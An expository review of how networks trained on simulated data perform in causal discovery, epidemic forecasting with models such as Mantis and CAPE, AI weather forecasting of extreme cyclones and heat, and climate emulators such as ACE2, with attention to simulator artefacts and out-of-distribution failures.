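A network can score well on simulated graphs by using accidental features of the simulator. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues, in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, warned about one such feature, which is that variance often rises along the causal order. Suppose a simulator generates the chain A → B → C as

- A = N₁
- B = A + N₂
- C = B + N₃

where each N is independent noise with a variance of 1. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 3, so anyone could recover the order by sorting the columns by variance. This would fail on real data, where variance depends on the units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000.

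The usual remedy is to rescale every variable to the same variance, as FoundCause, CDFM, TabCausal and AVICI do. One of FoundCause's 45 statistics still uses the original scale, so a little information about the variances can reach the model. Shuffling the columns, which Blöbaum and colleagues also do, prevents a network from learning the order in which the program created them but doesn't change their variances.

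Rescaling leaves some traces of the order. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C. The second is higher because B already carries noise from two sources. A chain running from C to A could produce the same correlations with different weights. But if the simulator always uses a weight of 1 and noise of the same size, the stronger correlation is always at the end of the chain, and a network can learn to rely on that. Varying the weights and the noise, as all three models do, weakens this clue.

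Simulated recording errors can also reveal the causal structure. CDFM's simulator sometimes rounds variables to coarse values, but only variables that have a cause in the graph. A network trained on such data could learn that a column with coarse values is probably an effect. This would mislead it if pain were raising patients' blood pressure and their clinic recorded pain on a five-point scale but blood pressure precisely.

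Blöbaum and colleagues designed their simulator to avoid this. Apart from the changes that imitate the Tübingen pairs, it applies rounding, measurement noise, extra zeros and changes of scale to causes and effects alike, so that none of these reveals which is the cause. They also include pairs whose columns have been shuffled separately, which destroys any relationship, and label them as having no arrow. They only tested removing parts of the network, so those tests don't show how much the precautions help.

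### Systems unlike the training set

Even if a simulator has no such artefacts, its systems may differ from the real one. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem using AVICI. The score was how often AVICI gave a true arrow a higher probability than an absent one, so guessing would score 50%. AVICI scored 98% on simulated systems with smooth random functions, which were similar to its training data. On 853 real measurements of the Sachs proteins, it scored 62%, while the much older PC method scored 67%.

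The researchers also trained networks on one kind of simulated system and tested them on another. Accuracy fell when the graphs, the noise or the equations differed, and different equations usually lowered it the most. In one test, accuracy fell from 100% to 66.5% for a network that only had to find which variables were linked, not the direction of the links.

Accuracy also fell when each component of the test data had appeared in training but the combination was new. For linear systems, this may be partly because the training set paired linear equations only with bell-curve noise, which can hide the direction of cause and effect. The test used uniform noise, which reveals the direction, but no linear system in the training set had contained that clue, so the network may not have learned to use it.

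Francesco Montagna and colleagues studied the same weakness in 2024. According to Deng and colleagues, Montagna's group attributed it mainly to gaps in the training data and recommended more variety. Li and colleagues provide evidence for this remedy. They trained two versions of TabCausal that differed only in the range of simulated systems used for training. On their tests, the narrow version had an F1 of 0.66 and the broad version 0.88. However, two of the seven test families, one with rapidly varying functions and one with multiplicative noise, use settings that only the broad training range covered.

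A stricter test used types of graph, equation and noise that were all absent from TabCausal's training. The table compares TabCausal's F1 with that of GIES, which is not trained on simulated systems.

| Test systems | TabCausal | GIES |
|---|---|---|
| Seven main families, without interventions | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Seven main families, with interventions | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| New types, without interventions | 0.42 | 0.41 |
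| New types, with interventions | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Both methods did worse on the new types, so these systems were probably harder in general. But TabCausal's large lead also nearly disappeared, so its advantage on the main families seems to come mostly from training on similar systems.

Deng and colleagues propose the opposite remedy, which is to simulate systems that resemble the dataset in question and train a new network on them. Their procedure has four steps:

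1. A traditional method, NOTEARS, produces a rough first graph from the real records.
2. A program makes 2,000 attempts to change the graph by adding, removing or reversing an arrow. It accepts or rejects each change using a score that rewards fit to the records and subtracts a point for every arrow. It keeps the last 200 graphs.
3. For each of these graphs, the program fits equations and noise to the real records, then uses them to simulate a new dataset.
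4. A network trains on the 200 simulated datasets, with their graphs as the labels, and then predicts the graph behind the real records.

On the Sachs measurements, this raised accuracy to 79%. The best-scoring graph from the search reached only 67%, so training the network improved on the search alone. The method also scored 80% on realistic simulated gene data, compared with 65% for AVICI. AVICI remained ahead, 98% to 92%, on the smooth random functions it had trained on.

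The method loses the main practical advantage of a pretrained network, an immediate answer for each new dataset. Its accuracy also depends on the starting graph. When the search began from a random graph, accuracy on the Sachs data was 59%, although a longer search reportedly narrows the gap. The Sachs graph has only 17 arrows, so a few changes can move the score considerably.

Training on tailored simulations also can't supply information missing from the records. In the bell-curve example, a simulator fitted with X as the cause and one fitted with Y as the cause would generate the same data, so the network would train on identical datasets with opposite labels. If the real system has an unrecorded confounder, all 200 simulators will leave it out, because their graphs contain only recorded variables.

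## Do simulator-trained epidemic models beat models trained on past outbreaks?

Nobody knows the true causal graph of most real systems, so claims about causal discovery are hard to check. Forecasts are easier to check because we can compare them with the figures reported a few weeks later. Epidemiologists also have decades of records and dozens of models trained on them, so epidemic forecasting is a good area in which to compare training on simulations with training on past outbreaks.

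### How Mantis's training outbreaks work

Dudley and colleagues generated new outbreaks throughout Mantis's training, so the network trained on each of its 400 million simulated days only once. They used a separate simulator for each route of transmission.

In the respiratory simulator, a susceptible person's daily rate of infection is

λ = β × s × m × (I + αA) / N

where β is the basic transmission rate, s adjusts it for the season and m for superspreading events. I is the number of infectious people with symptoms, A the number without, α how contagious the second group is relative to the first, and N the population. The chance of catching the disease that day is 1 − e^(−λ).

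For example, suppose a town of 100,000 people has 90,000 who are still susceptible, 1,000 who are infectious with symptoms, and 1,000 who are infectious without symptoms and half as contagious. If β is 0.4 and the other two multipliers are 1, λ is 0.006, and about 540 people catch the disease that day. A measure that cut transmission by a quarter would lower this to about 400.

To produce several waves, the program also changes β to a new random value at random times. It does not model the cause of each change, which could be a new variant, a reopening or a shift in people's behaviour. The network receives up to 112 weeks of the simulated agency's reported figures and predicts a range for future cases, hospital admissions or deaths.

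By default, the simulator package Reservoir discards outbreaks that die out at once, with fewer than ten infections (five for diseases that are always present), and draws new ones. This slightly skews the training set. As Dudley and colleagues note, the training outbreaks follow the chosen prior only on the condition that the epidemic took off. A network trained on them may therefore somewhat overestimate how often a handful of early cases spreads.

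### The test against 48 models

Dudley and colleagues tested Mantis on past outbreaks of six diseases, using two measures. Relative error is a model's average error divided by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the latest figure. The interval score also takes into account the model's stated uncertainty, and rises when the predicted ranges are wide or the outcomes fall outside them. It is also relative to the naive forecast, so on both measures lower is better and 1 means no improvement on that forecast.

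Mantis faced its strongest competition in forecasting weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states early in the pandemic. Dozens of teams sent forecasts to a hub run with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the hub combined them into an ensemble. These teams refitted their models every week and could correct odd results by hand. Mantis had a relative error of 0.65, against 0.66 for the ensemble, but the ensemble had the better interval score, 0.61 against 0.63. UMass-MechBayes, a single team's mechanistic model, had a relative error of 0.67 and an interval score of 0.63.

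The table compares Mantis with the best rival on each measure.

| Task | Relative error: Mantis | Best rival | Interval score: Mantis | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.65 | 0.66 (CDC ensemble) | 0.63 | 0.61 (CDC ensemble) |
| Local flu admissions | 0.85 | 1.10 (SARIMA) | 0.86 | 1.00 (SARIMA) |
| Visits for flu-like illness | 0.83 | 1.00 (smoothing) | 0.88 | 0.97 (SARIMA) |
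| Dengue | 0.75 | 0.94 (SARIMA) | 0.80 | 1.04 (smoothing) |
| Smallpox | 0.83 | 0.95 (SARIMA) | 0.84 | 1.04 (SARIMA) |
| Scarlet fever | 0.80 | 0.87 (LSTM) | 0.81 | 0.95 (smoothing) |
| Hepatitis B | 0.85 | 0.82 (LSTM) | 0.84 | 0.84 (SARIMA) |

Most of the 48 models were included only in the COVID-19 comparison. On every other task, Mantis was compared with three models: exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent figures; SARIMA, which extrapolates from recent values and seasonal patterns; and an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. The researchers refitted all three to the latest records before each forecast. On both flu tasks, none of the three had a lower error than the naive forecast, so Mantis's large lead there is over weak models.

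The LSTM, which was trained on records, had the lowest error on hepatitis B, although its interval score of 1.07 was much worse than Mantis's. People can carry hepatitis B for years, whereas the longest average infectious period in Mantis's training data was ten days. Dudley and colleagues take Mantis's respectable result as a sign that it generalises to unfamiliar diseases, but they concede that the hepatitis figures mostly fluctuate around a steady level, which leaves little to predict.

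Mantis's 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the outcome 87–92% of the time, depending on the task. Its timing could also be badly wrong. In the Brazilian state of Alagoas, it predicted the height of the 2004 dengue peak accurately but placed it 18 weeks too early.

The researchers also report that Mantis had a lower relative error eight weeks ahead than any hub model had at four. This comparison favours the longer forecast, because relative error is measured against a forecast that repeats the latest figure, which becomes less accurate as the weeks pass. Comparing the errors directly is fairer, and Mantis's eight-week error was still lower than the median hub model's four-week error.

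### The earlier network and the dengue test

Mantis grew out of *Simulation as Supervision*, a version of which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. The January 2026 preprint measures a model's forecasting skill as the percentage by which its average error is lower than the naive forecast's. On early COVID-19 deaths, Dudley and colleagues' simulation-trained network had a skill of 35.3%, compared with 13.0% for the hub's median model and 34.0% for its best.

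A health department would want the best forecast available, and the researchers' network beat the best hub model by 1.3 points. The researchers emphasise that their network nearly tripled the median skill, but many hub models were poor, with an average skill of −1. A skill of 35.3 equals a relative error of about 0.65, which is Mantis's score. If the two tests used comparable forecasts, Mantis's much larger training set brought no visible improvement on COVID-19.

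The dengue test measured how well the network forecasts when its simulator has the wrong mechanism. Mosquitoes carry dengue, but the network had trained only on simulated diseases that pass directly between people. On Brazilian dengue records, its error was still 24% lower than that of exponential smoothing, which had access to those records. Its error was also 57% lower than that of a physics-informed neural network (PINN), which was trained on the dengue records and penalized for departing from the equations of a human-to-human epidemic. The PINN comparison is weaker evidence, because the same type of model had more than twice the naive forecast's error on COVID-19.

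Dudley and colleagues suggest that the network learned general features of contagion, such as delays and the depletion of susceptible people. Alternatively, forecasting dengue a few weeks ahead may not require knowing how it spreads. Mantis did train on insect-borne outbreaks, and its dengue error was also 24% lower than that of exponential smoothing (0.75 against 0.99). The networks and test conditions may differ in other ways, but including the right transmission route in training made no obvious difference.

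### What happened without a realistic simulator

The earlier network did much worse when trained on outbreaks generated by a neural network fitted to COVID-19 cases, or by a textbook SEIR model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered at fixed rates. The version trained on SEIR outbreaks was the one that predicted runaway growth under lockdown.

In an SEIR model with no change in behaviour or policy, infections start to fall only once the susceptible share of the population drops below 1/R₀. If R₀ is 2.5, that happens after about 60% of people have caught the disease. A network trained only on such epidemics learns that early growth continues, and nothing in its training would lead it to predict that the curve will flatten when only a few per cent have been infected. Training it on outbreaks in which curves sometimes flatten early would be enough to improve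 its predictions, even if the data didn't show that a lockdown was the cause.

Dudley and colleagues also trained Mantis's architecture without simulations, using the first months of COVID-19 records and retraining it as more arrived. This model's error was 262% higher than Mantis's, which works out to a relative error of about 2.4, much worse than repeating the latest figure. The simple LSTM in the main test also learned from records but scored 1.37, so much of the gap probably comes from training a large network on too little data.

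A small network also did worse than the naive forecast, even when the researchers trained it on all 400 million simulated days. The network, an LSTM with about 1/200 as many parameters as Mantis, had an error 89% higher than Mantis's, or a relative error of about 1.2.

### Training on records of other diseases

A few months of data on one new disease doesn't fairly represent the historical data available to forecasters facing a new virus, who could instead train models on old records of other diseases. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (Osthus, Murph and colleagues, 2026), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared models trained on such records with simulator-trained models. None of the training sets included COVID-19 data.

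The researchers' real data were 2,167 time series on diseases such as influenza, mumps, tuberculosis and diphtheria, all available before 2020. Their simulated data came from MutAntiGen, a program that simulates individual people and a virus that evolves to escape their immunity. They varied its parameters widely, based on viruses as different as influenza, measles and Zika, then added noise, outliers and changes in speed. They trained identical small transformers on the real data, the simulated data, and both together. For the period from June 2020 to December 2022, each network used the previous 20 weeks of a state's COVID-19 cases to predict cases one to four weeks ahead.

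Networks trained on simulations did better than those trained on real records. The researchers resampled the forecasts 5,000 times to see how much this result depended on which forecasts were in the test. When the networks received total case counts, the simulation-trained one did better in over 75% of the samples, which is only moderately strong evidence. When they received a separate series for each viral variant, it did better in nearly all of them. Networks trained on both sources did better still, and the best of these, which also used variant data, had a relative error of 0.78 and a relative interval score of 0.63.

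The simulated set was about four times larger than the real one, so Osthus and colleagues repeated the training with equal numbers of examples. Accuracy levelled off at around a million examples, and the simulation-trained networks were still generally more accurate, so the size of the simulated set doesn't explain their advantage.

They then trained a classifier to tell the simulated curves from the old respiratory records, without showing it any COVID-19 data. It labelled over 90% of 20-week stretches of COVID-19 cases as simulated, which suggests that the simulated curves looked more like the pandemic than a century of other respiratory diseases did. Osthus and colleagues think that this resemblance explains the better forecasts, and that the combined set works best because the two sources cover different kinds of curve.

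This is good evidence for simulated training data, but the explanation is about the shapes of curves and doesn't involve causes. In MutAntiGen, waves arise as the virus evolves and immunity changes, while in Mantis's simulator they arise because the transmission rate jumps at random. Both simulators produced good COVID-19 forecasters, so we can't tell from forecast accuracy which account of the waves is right.

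*Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* describes a much simpler method, which searches a library of simulated outbreaks for curves resembling the recent data and builds its forecast from the matches. It was competitive with the models in the COVID-19 hub. A forecaster can therefore gain a lot from simulations by looking up similar curves, without representing infection.

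### Stronger rivals for familiar diseases

A new virus is the most favourable case for simulation because it has no past records. Traditional methods have much more data to learn from when a disease has a long history. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests this with CAPE, a forecaster from Emory University. CAPE's simulator builds random epidemic models from 12 compartments, such as exposed, hospitalised and vaccinated, and more than 20 kinds of transition between them.

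Trained only on simulations, CAPE had an average squared error of 0.161 across 17 diseases in US records, compared with 0.235 for ARIMA, a close relative of SARIMA that the researchers fitted to each series. CAPE had the lowest error of any model on 11 of the 17 diseases. However, nearly all of the difference in the averages comes from influenza, where ARIMA's error was 1.73 and CAPE's was 0.45. Over the other 16 diseases, the averages are 0.143 for CAPE and 0.142 for ARIMA. ARIMA had the lowest error on diphtheria, gonorrhoea, tuberculosis and typhoid.

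Pretraining CAPE on real records of various diseases reduced its error on six diseases by 46% on average, and pretraining it on simulated infection curves reduced the error by 47%. But real records were clearly better for gonorrhoea and rubella, and simulations for diphtheria and tuberculosis.

Liu and colleagues got a much larger improvement, a further 62%, when they also trained CAPE to predict the hidden compartments, such as how many people were exposed or immune. Only a simulator can supply labels for these compartments. But the change also added a new component to the network, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the component.

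Mantis's main results exclude general forecasting models, an important kind of competitor that learns from time series of all kinds, such as sales and electricity use. Dudley and colleagues tried two, Chronos and TimePFN, but left them out because they weren't competitive. In the earlier study, Chronos had only about a twelfth of the skill of the simulation-trained network.

Such models have since improved. *EpiCastBench* (2026) compared 15 methods, not including Mantis, on epidemic data and found that the general models Chronos-2 and TimesFM usually did best, with exceptions such as chickenpox. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the model used only past incidence to make short-term forecasts of respiratory illness in Europe that were competitive with those of specialist teams. Liu and colleagues found that CAPE still had a lower error than Chronos-2 and other general models. CAPE also detected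 78% of the events that should trigger an alert, compared with 64% for Moirai, one of the general models. As with the causal PFNs, all of these results except those from *EpiCastBench* were reported by developers of one of the models being compared.

### Hindsight and live forecasts

All these tests are retrospective, which can help the simulator-trained models by giving them data that forecasters didn't have at the time. Osthus and colleagues used case counts downloaded in September 2023, after corrections, while the hub's teams used the data agencies had published when they made each forecast. Four of the eight network configurations had a better interval score than the hub's ensemble, including the two that used simulations alone with matching kinds of input. None of those trained only on real records did. But Osthus and colleagues describe this as a benchmark, not a strict head-to-head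 comparison. The networks that received variant data couldn't have made their forecasts in real time, because laboratories take time to sequence and publish viral genomes.

Dudley and colleagues were more careful about this. As far as they could, they gave Mantis the figures available on each forecast date, including the original errors and gaps.

The other advantage, hindsight, is harder to remove because the people who built the simulators had lived through the pandemic. Mantis's developers used no COVID-19 data for training, but they chose parameter ranges that run from seasonal influenza to what they call "COVID-like pandemic dynamics". They knew that infected people without symptoms can spread a virus, that governments might impose lockdowns, and that reporting could be poor. Someone building the simulator in 2019 might have left some of this out, and the SEIR experiment shows how much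 worse the model could then perform. Osthus and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their simulator.

Design decisions can also give a model the benefit of hindsight. The Mantis team kept a simplified daily time step because they found it improved performance. If they measured that improvement on the outbreaks used in the final test, the results would overstate the model's accuracy, even though the training set contained no real data.

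Live forecasts would settle much of this. In January 2026, Dudley and colleagues wrote that Mantis was contributing to a new forecasting hub in Michigan for the 2025–26 respiratory season, and that they planned to submit forecasts to the CDC. They reported that by August they had tested it on 16 diseases and that public health agencies in several countries were using it. Neither account includes scores for the live forecasts, so the evidence for Mantis still comes from past outbreaks.

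### Predicting the effect of a policy

Even a perfect record of live forecasts wouldn't show that Mantis can predict what a lockdown or a vaccine would do. A forecast covers whatever governments end up doing. Suppose that a state has 100 deaths a week, and that among all the simulated outbreaks matching its recent history, 40% soon go into lockdown and have 80 deaths a week a month later. The other 60% have no lockdown and reach 200. The average is

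0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 200 = 152

A forecast of 152 does not help a governor decide whether a lockdown would save lives, even if it is the best available. Mantis takes past figures as input, such as deaths and hospital admissions, so users cannot enter a lockdown planned for next week. Even if they could, confounding from reactive lockdowns in the simulator could distort the difference between 80 and 200.

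The closest thing to a policy test used general forecasting models, not simulator-trained ones. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues estimated the effects of tighter COVID-19 restrictions in Italy in 2021 and of a 2023 campaign in Paris to immunise against RSV, a respiratory virus. To make such an estimate, a user gives the model only pre-policy figures and treats its forecast as what would have happened without the policy. If the model predicts 10,000 cases and 6,000 occur, the policy apparently prevented 4,000.

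That subtraction is right only if nothing else changed and the forecast describes a world without the policy. People may have become more cautious at the same time as the government acted. And if the model was trained on many outbreaks in which governments stepped in as cases rose, its forecast may already include some intervention, which would make the policy look less effective than it was. Nobody knows the true number of cases prevented in Italy, so the estimate can't be checked.

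Reservoir supplies known answers for simulated closures, and Dudley and colleagues list estimating the effects of interventions among its uses, but they report no results for Mantis on that task. Mantis might fail at it, since Dyer and colleagues' surrogates failed on lockdowns after training without them. If a future version of Mantis passed such a test, it would have learned Reservoir's rule for closures. A health department would still need evidence from real closures before relying on Mantis's estimates.

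## What do weather, climate and robotics show about simulation against records?

Epidemiologists can rarely compare a model's prediction about a policy with the real result, but weather forecasters can check a forecast within days. Climate scientists can rerun a simulated planet with a different amount of carbon dioxide, and a robot can try an action and measure what happens.

### Weather records are partly simulated

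Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Nobody measured the temperature, wind and humidity at every height over every ocean, so ECMWF combined the available measurements with a physics model. The result is called a reanalysis. Its producers build it by repeating four steps:

1. The physics model runs forward a few hours from the latest estimate of the atmosphere.
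2. A program compares this short forecast with measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites.
3. The program moves the forecast towards the measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.
4. The corrected estimate becomes the starting point for the next short forecast.

Suppose the model forecasts 20°C at some location, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 23°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives the thermometer four times the weight of the forecast:

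(1 × 20 + 4 × 23) / 5 = 22.4°C

Where there are no measurements nearby, the estimate stays close to the model's forecast. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe ERA5 as a physical model with relatively small adjustments to fit observations. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from a simulator and, as Wilke points out, inherits the simulator's assumptions.

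Most AI weather models also start each new forecast from an estimate made this way. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, the AI models' data, starting conditions and benchmarks will too.

A reanalysis differs from an ordinary simulation because measurements are used to correct it repeatedly, which keeps it close to what happened. This makes it more realistic but limits it to the one history that the Earth has had.

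### Training without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested what happens when that history lacks the event a forecaster cares about. They used FourCastNet, a network that predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding its predictions back in as input. They trained it from scratch on different versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

One version of the training data included every moment. Another left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version left out the same number of moments, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones. The researchers trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023,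 all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast them fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. The networks trained without them barely predicted pressures below 980 hPa. If a forecast started when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. The control networks, whose training set was also reduced, did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller training set wasn't the cause.

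Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because all the networks were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

The reduced training set contained pressures below 988 hectopascals only in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released by condensing water. The network evidently learned little about low pressure in tropical cyclones from examples of it in other storms.

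Strong cyclones from a different ocean were more useful. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still predicted that storms there would intensify, and on 3 of the 13 test storms in that ocean they matched networks trained on the full dataset. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which the AI model GraphCast forecast well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

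FourCastNet forecast familiar storms well without learning all of their physics. In ERA5, the wind and pressure around a strong cyclone satisfy a balance of forces that follows from the equations of motion. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, even when it had trained on all the data.

Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate very strong cyclones and adding them to the training data. They haven't tested this, and they note that placing an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere would be difficult.

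### Record-breaking heat

Some AI models also underestimate extremes when trained on data with no extremes removed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines cases from 2020 in which a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, including 162,751 heat records. On ordinary weather, GraphCast and most of the other AI models tested usually beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. On record heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all of them at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

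But *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so they forecast an average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of 36°C, the forecast that minimizes squared error is 37.2°C, so the model will not forecast the record of 42°C even if it has learned the odds exactly. HRES produces one physically possible outcome, which can be 42°C.

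Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possibilities. In three-day forecasts of record heat in 2022, the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2's probabilities had 24% less error than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its probabilities were still less accurate than WeatherNext 2's.

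This result answers much of the criticism from Zhang and colleagues, but it doesn't refute the cyclone experiment. A heat record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else in the training data, whereas the cyclones in Sun and colleagues' test were stronger than any tropical storm the network had trained on.

AI models trained on records now do well on recent cyclones too, with some exceptions. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5 also underestimates these winds, and FGN may have learned some of that error from it, although its developers fine-tuned it on a better dataset.

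The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones also trained the model on a historical database of cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its forecasts of track, intensity and size for 2023–2025 gave at least one more day of warning, on average, than leading operational models.

Learning from records usually works better than running the simulator for predicting the next few days' weather. Climate research, unlike these studies, compares networks trained on records with networks trained on simulations.

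### Warmer seas without more carbon dioxide

Climate scientists often ask about conditions outside the historical range. In one standard experiment, they make the sea surface 4 degrees warmer everywhere and leave carbon dioxide unchanged. In another, they suddenly quadruple carbon dioxide. Neither change appears in the records, but a physics-based climate model can simulate both, so researchers can use its results to check a faster emulator.

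The Allen Institute for AI trained two versions of its emulator ACE2 with the same architecture. It trained ACE2-ERA5 on the reanalysis and ACE2-SHiELD on runs of SHiELD, a physics model from a US government laboratory. Those runs used observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from 1940 onwards. Both versions take sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs and predict the atmosphere six hours at a time.

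Both emulators failed the test with warmer seas. In physics models, warmer seas also warm the land, but the emulators predicted that the land would cool and that the air over the sea would warm only slightly. Like the climate emulators that Yao and colleagues described, they had learned to treat some of the warming caused by the sea as an effect of carbon dioxide. Training on simulated data didn't prevent this because the simulations had followed historical conditions.

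*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) reports that ACE2-ERA5's warming over land disappears if carbon dioxide is held fixed while the seas warm as they did historically. The land still warms in physics models under the same conditions.

Greater variety in the training runs solved part of the problem. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) ran SHiELD with a simple ocean that can warm up. They trained an emulator on 40 years of simulated weather at each of three carbon dioxide levels (recent, doubled and quadrupled), then tested it at three times the recent level, which was not in the training data. The emulator's errors in average surface temperature and rainfall were 74% and 70% lower than those of a coarser version of SHiELD, and the emulator ran about 100 times faster than the full version. This was interpolation between levels in the training data, but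 historical records could not have provided the training needed for it.

The emulator failed when the researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide. In SHiELD, the ocean warms over several years and the lower atmosphere warms with it. In the emulator, the ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but the atmosphere jumped almost at once to its final state, gaining heat that had no source. In every training run, the climate had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide level. The emulator had apparently learned which climate goes with each level, not how carbon dioxide changes the atmosphere over six hours.

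### Varying the two causes separately

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, then produced runs in which carbon dioxide varied independently of the sea. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years. In every run, the sea warmed by 1 degree per year, while carbon dioxide changed every 30 days to

X = 2ⁿ × X₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the recent level. Carbon dioxide could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the recent level to 16 times that level, whatever the temperature of the sea.

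The researchers trained a new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, on 90 years of simulated weather. A third of the data came from runs that followed history, a third from settled climates and a third from the random runs. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on 90 years without the random runs. The table shows how the emulators did.

| Emulator | Training data | Seas 4 degrees warmer | Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled |
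|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2-ERA5 | Reanalysis | Land cools | – |
| ACE2-SHiELD | Simulated history | Land cools | – |
| ACE2-SOM | Simulated settled climates | – | Atmosphere changes almost at once |
| New architecture, no random runs | Simulated history and settled climates | Better, but still inaccurate | Slower, but still too fast |
| ACE2S-SHiELD+ | The same, plus random runs | Typical error of 0.22 degrees | Closely follows SHiELD |

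This is some of the clearest evidence that simulated interventions can teach a network to separate two causes. Both versions of the new emulator were trained on the same amount of data from the same simulator. Varying carbon dioxide at random served the same purpose as randomly assigning treatment in an experiment.

Including the random runs in the training data also mattered more than enforcing energy conservation. Clark and colleagues found that, without these runs, forcing the emulator to conserve energy improved its response to the sudden quadrupling, but not enough to match SHiELD. With the runs, the emulator approximately conserved energy even when it wasn't forced to.

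ACE2S-SHiELD+ can't separate the effects of other greenhouse gases or of airborne particles, because the runs didn't vary them. Its sea ice follows the same yearly pattern however warm the planet gets. In the sixth century of one of four 1,000-year test runs, the global temperature rose by 1.6 degrees over about eight years for no physical reason.

### Can built-in physics replace simulated climates?

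Another approach is to train on the reanalysis but build some of the causal knowledge into the model. Google's NeuralGCM does this by computing the large-scale motion of the air from physical equations and using a neural network for the rest. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) found that the air near the surface warmed by 0.86 degrees for each degree of sea warming in NeuralGCM, compared with 1.05 in standard climate models. NeuralGCM did much better than ACE2-ERA5, although both learned from the same reanalysis.

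NeuralGCM's equations didn't remove the need for other data. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that the model's climate drifted in tests with warmer seas, and that training on simulations of warmer climates would probably be necessary.

Some purely neural models trained on the reanalysis also respond to warmer seas more realistically than ACE2 does. One of them, DLESyM, may do so partly because its input included warmer values over land. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, reports that DLESyM's developers fill the land areas of its sea-temperature map with values interpolated from the nearby sea, and that they raised those values too in the warming tests. Most of the models in the comparison predicted temperatures that were too low for the warmer years after their training period.

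Models trained on simulator data, like those trained on records, can fail outside the range of their training data. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes a network that learned small-scale processes from a simulated present-day climate and failed when the simulated seas were 4 degrees warmer. A network trained only on the warmer climate failed at the poles of the present-day climate, which were colder than anything in its training data. A third network, trained on half a year of data from each climate, worked in both and in the climates between them.

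### What an emulator copies and what it loses

A model trained on a simulator also learns the simulator's errors. Gan Zhang's *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) compares ACE2 emulators with their training data. The SHiELD simulator produces 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days as the ERA5 reanalysis, depending on the threshold for a hot day. ACE2-SHiELD reproduced this excess, while ACE2-ERA5 roughly matched ERA5. ACE2S-SHiELD+, the emulator that had learned to separate carbon dioxide from sea temperature, matched SHiELD's number of hot days to within 1.4%. A city planning for heatwaves would do better with the emulator trained on records, at least while the climate stays close to its historical range.

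An emulator can also miss a mechanism that its simulator contains. In SHiELD, rain soaks into the soil and keeps evaporating for weeks. The ACE2 emulators have no variable for soil moisture, and in summer they kept only 17–23% of the relationship between evaporation and the rain that had fallen two to four weeks earlier. When Zhang removed the effect of soil moisture from the original data, more than 90% of this relationship disappeared, confirming that it depends on the soil. ACE2-ERA5, which was trained on reanalysis, had the same weakness. The choice between simulation and reanalysis made little difference because the developers had left soil moisture out of both training sets.

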